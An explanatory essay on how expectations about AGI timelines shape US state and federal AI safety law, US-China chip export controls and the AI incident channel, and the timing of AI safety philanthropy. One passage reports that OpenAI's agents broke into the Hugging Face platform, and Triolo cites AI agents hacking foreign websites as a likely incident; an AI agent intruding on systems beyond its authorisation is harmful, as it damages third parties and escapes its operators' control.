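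Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of developers' compliance. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, which are mostly about the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

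Two California bills from 2025 were meant to increase the supply of outside checkers for AI. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. Private standards can change faster than a statute, which helps if AI is advancing quickly. But a company might keep its legal protection even when the harm came from an ability the certifiers didn't know to look for. The more modest AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill became law that year. In New York, a bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

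AI could change a lot before Illinois's audit requirement begins. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, but developers don't need an audit until 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay will give them time to build compliance programmes. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the leading models will use about 11 times as much by 2028 as when the law was signed. By January 2029, when the state agency's first report recommending changes to the law is due, they will use about 55 times as much.

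California moves somewhat faster. From January 2027, its technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but only the legislature can adopt the changes. New York's new office can write rules, including extra reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. Another bill in the New York State Senate would require the office to review its rules every year in light of technical advances. The EU Commission has the strongest power to keep up with these advances because it can amend its compute threshold without a new law.

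### Whether to legislate on a forecast

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried publicly in 2025 about policies that would be useful only if timelines were short. He thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term. Yet the measures he had recommended to governments would all be useful whether it came in 2030 or 2040. They included outside testing of models, better monitoring of the economy, more electricity and tighter security at AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions and wrote that they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

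His difficulty was that stronger action could backfire if he was wrong about the date. If someone dramatised a particular misuse of AI to get politicians' attention and it didn't happen, the politicians might ignore the next warning. The publicity might also give somebody the idea of trying it.

As a rough calculation, suppose a law requiring government approval before every release would cost $50 billion over five years in delayed products, and would help only if AGI arrived in that time. Under the constant yearly chance used earlier, a 2031 median gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, so the law would be worthwhile if it prevented at least $100 billion of damage if AGI arrived. Under a 2045 median the chance is 17%, and the law would have to prevent about $300 billion. People who disagree about timelines could therefore reasonably disagree about this law. They could more easily agree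 on a disclosure law costing $1 billion, which would need to prevent only $2 billion of damage under the 2031 median or $6 billion under the 2045 median.

The American laws that passed require companies only to publish, report and keep their promises, and none makes a company wait for permission. California's SB 1047 would have required more, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not cite distant danger as a reason, and he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

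Opponents of state AI laws emphasise their cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers all state AI laws, and frontier laws are a small part of these. But the same reasoning applies to frontier laws, because a delay costs more if AI is more valuable and arrives sooner. Short timelines therefore make both safety and avoiding delay more important.

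Other critics think the industry has weakened the laws too much. Earlier proposals in California included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, which SB 53 left out (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the act after technology companies lobbied, and that legislators agreed to change it the following year. The March 2026 amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law.

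The laws themselves provide good evidence for this criticism. According to the legislative findings in both California and New York, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the legislatures largely turned existing practice into a legal duty. Anthropic, which already published such a framework, endorsed SB 53. The laws still add something, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise without paying a fine. And the outside sponsors of SB 53 listed in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* were advocacy groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project, not AI companies. But if AGI is only a few years away, requiring companies to do largely what they already did in 2025 is weak preparation for it.

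### Whether states may legislate at all

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that this was too blunt for a technology that could fundamentally change the world within two years. He wanted a national transparency standard, and objected to blocking state laws while Congress had nothing to replace them. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senators also worried about children's safety and states' rights, so the vote doesn't show how many of them accepted Amodei's timeline.

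His argument depends on when AGI arrives. On the earlier figures, AGI has a 75% chance of arriving during a ten-year ban under the 2031 median, compared with 31% under the 2045 median. The chance is 34% for a three-year ban under the 2031 median, about the same as for a ten-year ban under the 2045 median. Congress has since moved towards three years. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for that long (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In exchange it would require audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections nationally, according to EY. A safety group still thought it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator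 from Utah, objected to the length of the ban, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The White House has tried to override state laws without Congress. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says neither the president nor the agency has the power to void state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The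 pressure may still have worked in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

The administration has asked for very little in place of the state laws. According to Defense One (2026), a June 2026 order encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline, and forbids agencies to require licences or advance approval. At least under this president, agencies therefore cannot impose the kind of burdensome rules that make sense mainly on short timelines.

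Many defenders of state power would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government. In their view, states regulate frontier models because Congress hasn't. The National Governors Association asked Congress in November to let the federal government handle national and international risks while states govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia proposes a similar split, though he also plans to reintroduce a frontier safety bill in Utah.

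Congress may now do so on different terms. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and would bar states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan has since said that she wants the act to set a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Democrats would be well short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override his veto, even with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

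Trahan's new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. No state law specifically addresses this. Britain's institute warned that it could speed up AI as early as 2027, and the new Congress that would take up the bill doesn't meet until January of that year.

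## Export controls, infrastructure policy and the race between the United States and China

American governments have left their own AI companies largely free to build what they like while working hard to limit what China can build. Since October 2022 the United States has banned or rationed sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers. Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both tried to speed up data centre construction at home. Politicians often describe this as a race to AGI, or lately to superintelligence, but the official documents behind these policies mostly cite older worries about weapons, jobs and trade.

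### Why a lead of months could matter

If the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, the value of that lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every five months, as it recently has in hacking, the American models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long. If AI took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, they could handle tasks 64 times as long. A government that expects this speedup in 2028 would give up a lot to be six months ahead when it starts, while one that expects slow progress until the 2050s would hardly care.

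To benefit from a lead in AI, a state also has to turn it into power before its rival catches up. Armed forces take a decade or more to buy a new fighter aircraft, so a six-month lead in AI makes little difference there. By contrast, a model that finds software flaws can be useful for hacking the day it is ready. The argument that a few months' lead matters is therefore strongest for cyberattack and defence, intelligence, and AI research.

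A government that accepts this argument will try to keep chips from its rival, since nobody can train a leading model without them. It will speed up construction of power stations and data centres at home, and guard its companies against spies, because a rival that stole a leading model's weights would quickly catch up. But a government that has never thought about AGI could do all of this too, since advanced chips help design missiles, data centres bring investment, and trade secrets are worth protecting.

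### Dates and reasons in the official documents

The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sellers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and officials were to refuse most applications. The bureau argued that China was using such chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its citizens. The only future year in its explanation is 2030, China's target date for leading the world in AI.

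Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser had given a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible. This argument could reflect an expectation of AGI by 2030 or a concern only with weapons such as missiles. Officials again cited China's military modernisation when they tightened the controls a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

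Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came closer to discussing AGI, though it gave no year for its arrival. Biden wrote that the causes of recent AI progress showed little sign of weakening, and he expected models to become more powerful and more general. He told agencies to make it easier to build data centres and power lines, to prioritise countering espionage against AI companies, and to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. His main warning was that America could lose ground to its rivals if its government adopted AI too slowly.

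A month later, the first recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. AI and data-centre companies would get multi-year contracts, and their supplies would get top defence priority. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is stricter than most definitions, and it too gave no date. Critics such as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an open American bid for superintelligence would give China a reason to sabotage it.

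In January 2025, days before he left office, Biden extended the chip controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. Trump's officials dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on his second day in office. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to invest up to $500 billion of private money over four years in data centres for OpenAI. Trump promised to use emergency powers to get the electricity built. The companies mentioned AGI as a goal, without a date, while Trump talked mostly about jobs and keeping the technology in America. Spread evenly, the investment would come to $125 billion a year, about a third of what the five hyperscalers spent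 in 2025, so Stargate added to a boom that was already under way.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. It recommends faster permits for data centres and chip factories, a stronger electricity grid, secure data centres for the military, and ways to check where exported chips end up. It also recommends selling American AI, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. The plan gives no date for AGI and describes a race largely for growth, military strength and market share.

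The market-share argument also helps explain why Trump loosened the chip controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. A seller has to show that the sales won't delay orders for American customers, submit to independent testing, and ship China no more than half as many of the chips as it sells in the United States. The bureau said its aim was American leadership in AI, again without giving a date. In November Trump suggested selling China the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That is close to the policy Sullivan had given up. It suits a long contest in which one side always stays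 a generation ahead, but would make little sense if Trump thought the contest would be decided in 2028.

By then officials were also moving to restrict China's remote access to AI chips. The licence requirement already covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as the bureau confirmed in May (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026)), but Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres owned by others. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a think-tank estimate that put rented capacity at up to a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

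A rule of 16 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Roughly 760 H200 chips would reach it. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the American state laws begin to apply. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a leading model quickly.

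The stated purpose of the new restrictions is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This refers to AI more directly than the reasons for the 2022 controls did, but SI (super intelligence) is now simply the administration's word for AI. The timing also has an ordinary explanation. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, while under scrutiny over his ties to a former executive of a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

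### What the Biden White House expected

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a timeline that the documents left out. In March 2025, he said on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit. He defended the chip controls by arguing that such systems would bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and that America had to lead.

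Klein pressed Buchanan on why officials had prepared so little for the loss of jobs if they believed this, and Buchanan had no finished plan to describe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the forecast itself, arguing that language models still invented facts and reasoned unreliably, and that more computing power hadn't fixed these problems.

Buchanan's account is also weak evidence about how the controls began. He was speaking more than two years later, and in 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for even "weakly general AI" was 2042. His account fits the 2024 memorandum and the rule on model weights much better. But officials may still have had AGI in mind, though the documents don't mention it. American law allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, so they had good reason to write about nuclear weapons and surveillance whatever they privately expected.

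Sullivan has since spoken more openly about the prospect. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that Biden's approach of competing hard while managing the rivalry through constant diplomacy could withstand even "very powerful artificial intelligence".

### What Chinese leaders want from AI

If China isn't trying to reach AGI early, much of the American argument for a race fails. The Chinese government treats AI as one priority among many, and when its leaders discuss AI they talk mostly about factories, services and national competitiveness. In an essay for a magazine overseen by the internet regulator, the science minister, Yin Hejun, called AI a new focus of competition between great powers, but he hardly mentioned AI that could do everything people can. The dated targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for adoption. AI devices and agents are meant to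 reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China has no central AGI project comparable to the Manhattan Project, and its leading AI companies have far less money than their American rivals.

Evidence that China is pursuing AGI grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says openly that he wants to build AGI. Within weeks he had met the premier, Li Qiang, and Xi Jinping. New investment commitments followed, and Xi has pointed to the state drive that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite in the 1960s and 1970s as a model for technology. Several local governments have published policies on AGI. But much of the excitement over DeepSeek was about applications, and companies added its models to products ranging from the messaging service WeChat to air conditioners.

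Translation makes the dispute harder to settle. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any modern chatbot. When the Politburo used the phrase in 2023 to call for attention to the technology, readers who expected a race could take it as evidence of one.

China's chip purchases may be better evidence of Beijing's AGI timeline than its speeches are. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected AGI within three years would want every chip it could get. Passing them up to protect a domestic industry makes more sense on a timeline of ten or twenty years. Chinese AI companies seem to be in more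 of a hurry. They rent chips abroad, and Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three others developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips, as Singh reports. But if Chinese companies can get Blackwells, the low number of H200 orders is weaker evidence of Beijing's timeline.

### When chip controls help and when they backfire

Export controls slow China now, but they also give it a stronger reason to make its own chips. Once China can do so, the United States will no longer be able to cut off its supply. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI arrives.

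Suppose the controls keep China short of computing power for ten years, after which its factories match America's. The table uses the same constant yearly chance of AGI as before, starting at the end of 2026.

| When AGI arrives | 2031 median | 2045 median |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten years, while China is short of chips | 75% | 31% |
| After ten years | 25% | 69% |
| Between years 10 and 15 | 13% | 12% |

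If China would otherwise have kept buying American chips indefinitely, the controls do harm when AGI arrives after year ten. If that harm is as large as their benefit when AGI arrives earlier, the controls are a good bet under the 2031 median, with odds of three to one that they help, and a bad bet under the 2045 median, with odds of less than one to two.

But China was subsidising chip factories long before 2022. If the controls only bring its self-sufficiency forward from year 15 to year 10, they do harm only if AGI arrives between those years, and they look worthwhile under both medians. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore disagree about export controls because they disagree about what China would have done without them.

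Weak demand for the H200 suggests that resuming chip sales doesn't stop China from building its own, though earlier controls may be why China no longer trusts American suppliers. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which would keep the controls useful for a long time, but he has an interest in defending the administration's policy. The benefit of the controls so far is uncertain. After four years, Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind in Britain's hacking tests, though the gap might have been even smaller without the controls.

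Chinese retaliation against export controls does immediate harm, whenever AGI arrives. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and China could again restrict exports of rare earths and metals such as gallium and germanium, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### The dialogue on superintelligence

Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. That November Biden and Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

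In late September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House called this the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Using the term is no more evidence that Xi expects AGI soon than that Trump does. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents would count.

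Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. No US federal law yet requires such reports, so US officials might not learn of an incident in time to warn China. Triolo's example of a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July. Because AI agents can already do this, officials may want a hotline whether they expect AGI in two years or in thirty.

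Bessent said in early November that the two sides had established the dialogue and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

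At the same summit Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which leaves little room for the agreement Burnham wants from the G20 in 2027. Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress convenes.

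## How funders of AI safety changed what they pay for and how fast

Private donors pay for much of the AI safety research that happens outside companies and governments. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It attributes the increase to shorter timelines and an expected wave of donations from people who have grown rich on AI.

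### Whether to give now or later

A donor who waits can invest the money and give more later, but the grant may come too late to help. Suppose investments return 7% a year. Each year there is a chance *h* that the useful period ends, for example because AI has become so capable that the research can no longer change how it turns out. Suppose also that a dollar of grants achieves a fraction *d* less each year, because other donors have already paid for the best projects. Waiting a year multiplies the expected value of a donation by

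1.07 × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *d*)

This is above 1, so that waiting pays, roughly when 7% is more than *h* + *d*.

| Expected value of $100 after waiting | *h* = 2% | *h* = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One year, *d* = 0 | $105 | $91 |
| Ten years, *d* = 0 | $161 | $39 |
| Ten years, *d* = 5% | $96 | $23 |

If the useful period has a 2% chance of ending each year, its median end is 34 years away. At 15%, the median is about four years away. If *d* is zero, giving now and waiting are equally good when the median is about ten years away. So if the useful period ends when AGI arrives, a donor with a 2045 median should wait and one with a 2031 median should give now. But in the last row, where grants become 5% less effective each year, even a donor with very long timelines gains nothing by waiting.

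The formula doesn't imply that a donor should spend everything at once, because a research group can't use ten years of money in one year. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled the best spending schedule for all AI safety donors together. They tentatively concluded that donors, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital each year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. They wrote that earlier research had favoured a "patient philanthropist" who invests now to give more later.

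*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model that never recommends spending more than 5% a year, even with a short AGI timeline. Its author says the model is wrong but may still be right in the ways that matter. Both models recommend faster spending when timelines are shorter, but their recommended rates can differ by a factor of seven.

### How much the funders gave

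The table shows spending on AI safety only. Coefficient Giving's figures come from its own post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2024 figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) are estimates from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The later figures for the other funders come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

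| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | – | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $2 million | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | – | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $13 million | $35 million | $30 million |
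| Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academics | – | $10 million | $20 million |
| LTFF, which makes small grants | $4 million | about $3 million a year | – |

The bulletin's estimates for the 11 funders it lists add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. The 2026 total is about 0.2% of what the five hyperscalers plan to spend that year. These totals don't include government grants, such as those from the British institute's Alignment Project.

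These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 includes security work and programmes that train and recruit people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025 for technical safety research alone. An outside estimate for 2024 was $63.6 million.

The FTX Future Fund's grants are the hardest to total. The money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The known grants run only to August of that year, and some may never have reached their intended recipients, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The fund affected later budgets mainly by disappearing, which cost the field several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*.

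### What they wrote about timelines

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety well before short timelines were common. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, as Berger (2025) recalls in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, which under the formula is a strong reason to wait.

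But the field was so small that the value of early grants could grow faster than invested money. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first group under its present format had five fellows. MATS now takes several groups a year, with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its former scholars work full-time in AI safety and security. Training someone who later trains others can easily beat a 7% return, so long timelines were a reason to fund people early.

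The next expansions had causes other than timelines. *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* (2024) linked a "chaotic macro environment" to a decision to do more about catastrophic risks. In early 2025 Coefficient's technical team noticed that more capable models had made safety experiments easier. It concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked good research ideas, and its technical giving more than tripled that year. Better models increased giving directly, because there was more useful work to pay for.

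Explicit arguments based on AGI timelines came in 2026. In March, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that people who expected AGI soon had recently made far better predictions than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, but it hadn't. He admitted in a footnote that projecting past trends in this way can also drive bubbles. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later.

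In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. Their timelines had shortened because of better models, AI that can write software by itself, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the technology. The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and June 2026, so the funder based its beliefs more on what it saw AI do than on the crowd's forecast.

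The second reason is a version of *d* in the formula. Coefficient expects much more philanthropic money within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. Money that reaches them today is worth more than the same sum in two years. This would be a reason to hurry even if AGI were decades away. Coefficient also says most of its AI work is worth doing under long timelines, and only one of its teams, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, plans specifically for AI arriving within a few years. The others plan for a range of dates.

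### Which grants gained and which lost

The most visible change is that funders make grants faster. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after his first conversation with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Smaller funders also compete on speed. Manifund can process a grant in days, and Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, plans four rounds a year with less paperwork than SFF's similar process.

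Grants also got larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and grantmakers have since recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years. Some of this money pays for computing power and for salaries that can compete with those of AI companies.

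Funding for evaluations and policy grew early. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, some of which the American and British governments use to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. It also made its first open call for proposals on AI governance. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four years. Both kinds of work produce results within a year or two, though they also became more urgent as models improved and evaluators had more dangerous abilities to look for.

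Slower work lost value relative to faster work. Assuming the same constant yearly chance of AGI as earlier, a five-year doctorate has an 83% chance of ending before AGI if the median forecast is 2045, but 50% if it is 2031. For a six-month fellowship, the chance falls from 98% to 93%. A funder that accepts the 2031 median should value the doctorate 40% less and the fellowship 5% less.

The evidence that funders acted on this is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Schmidt Sciences, the most academic of the large funders, expects to double its AI safety grants in 2026 while Coefficient nearly triples its own, so academic research may be getting a smaller share of a much larger total. But Coefficient's posts don't announce a cut to doctoral funding, and the kind of alignment research Resolution plans can take years.

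Individual researchers have a better case that they lost out. LTFF, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, pays out less than it used to and warns of delays. Large funders can't easily replace it because they are shorter of staff time than money, and investigating a $50,000 grant takes time that could go to a $50 million one. In 2026 the training organisation BlueDot Impact began making small, fast grants of this kind and expects to give about $4 million.

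### Whether AI crowded out other causes

Short timelines do not seem to have pulled money away from global health at Coefficient, the funder that changed most, because its global health funding grew faster than its AI safety funding. In 2024 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective health programmes. It committed $1 billion for 2026, though it had made only $373 million of grants by the end of November. A further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 brings the three-year total to $4.5 billion (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

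Reid explains that Moskovitz and Tuna have long wanted to give faster, and that saving a life will soon cost more because more donors are on the way. The second reason is the *d* argument applied to malaria. Reid doesn't mention the date of AGI. Since the same donors sped up their giving in areas where timelines hardly matter, part of the increase in AI safety money would probably have happened without shorter timelines.

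AI safety could have crowded out other causes even though their funding grew, because it might otherwise have grown more. Berger wrote in March that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes. AI safety has more plausibly drawn resources from work on nuclear weapons and international relations than from malaria nets, since that work also depends on people who worry about global catastrophes.

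In late 2025, effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, disagreed over whether their movement had staked too much on imminent AGI. A critic argued in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that it had. One defender replied that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify the spending, and that an expected-value calculation already counts what the money could have done elsewhere. Another participant objected that whether the spending was justified also depended on the risk of other catastrophes, which he thought could be 1–2% a year.

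The 10% reply supports funding AI safety but gives little reason to do it quickly. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, so under the formula a donor should wait unless grants lose at least 6% of their effectiveness each year. Defending both the amount and the speed of the spending requires either a much higher probability or the expected wave of new donors.

### Money from AI shares

Coefficient has so far relied mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, of which AI shares were a small part. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million in November 2025, compared with about $11 billion of personal wealth and $10 billion in their foundation, Good Ventures. The new money will depend far more on AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's listing price in November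 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

Berger told Smith that donations from AI wealth could reach about $40 billion a year if both companies listed and donors gave away 10% of their assets annually. But most Anthropic employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring, and they may prefer to wait longer. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion in November, and a donor who expects even a fraction of that growth to continue can justify keeping their shares at *h* = 15%.

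Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI models increasingly depends on the valuations of the companies that build them. This partly suits the field. If AGI seems close, AI shares will probably be high, so donors will have the most to give when the need is most urgent. If progress stalls, the shares will fall, but the danger will be less immediate. The field would lose funding when it still needed it if share prices crashed while the technology kept advancing, as happened with internet companies after 2000. Other causes also depend on AI valuations. Coefficient has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets, as Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports.

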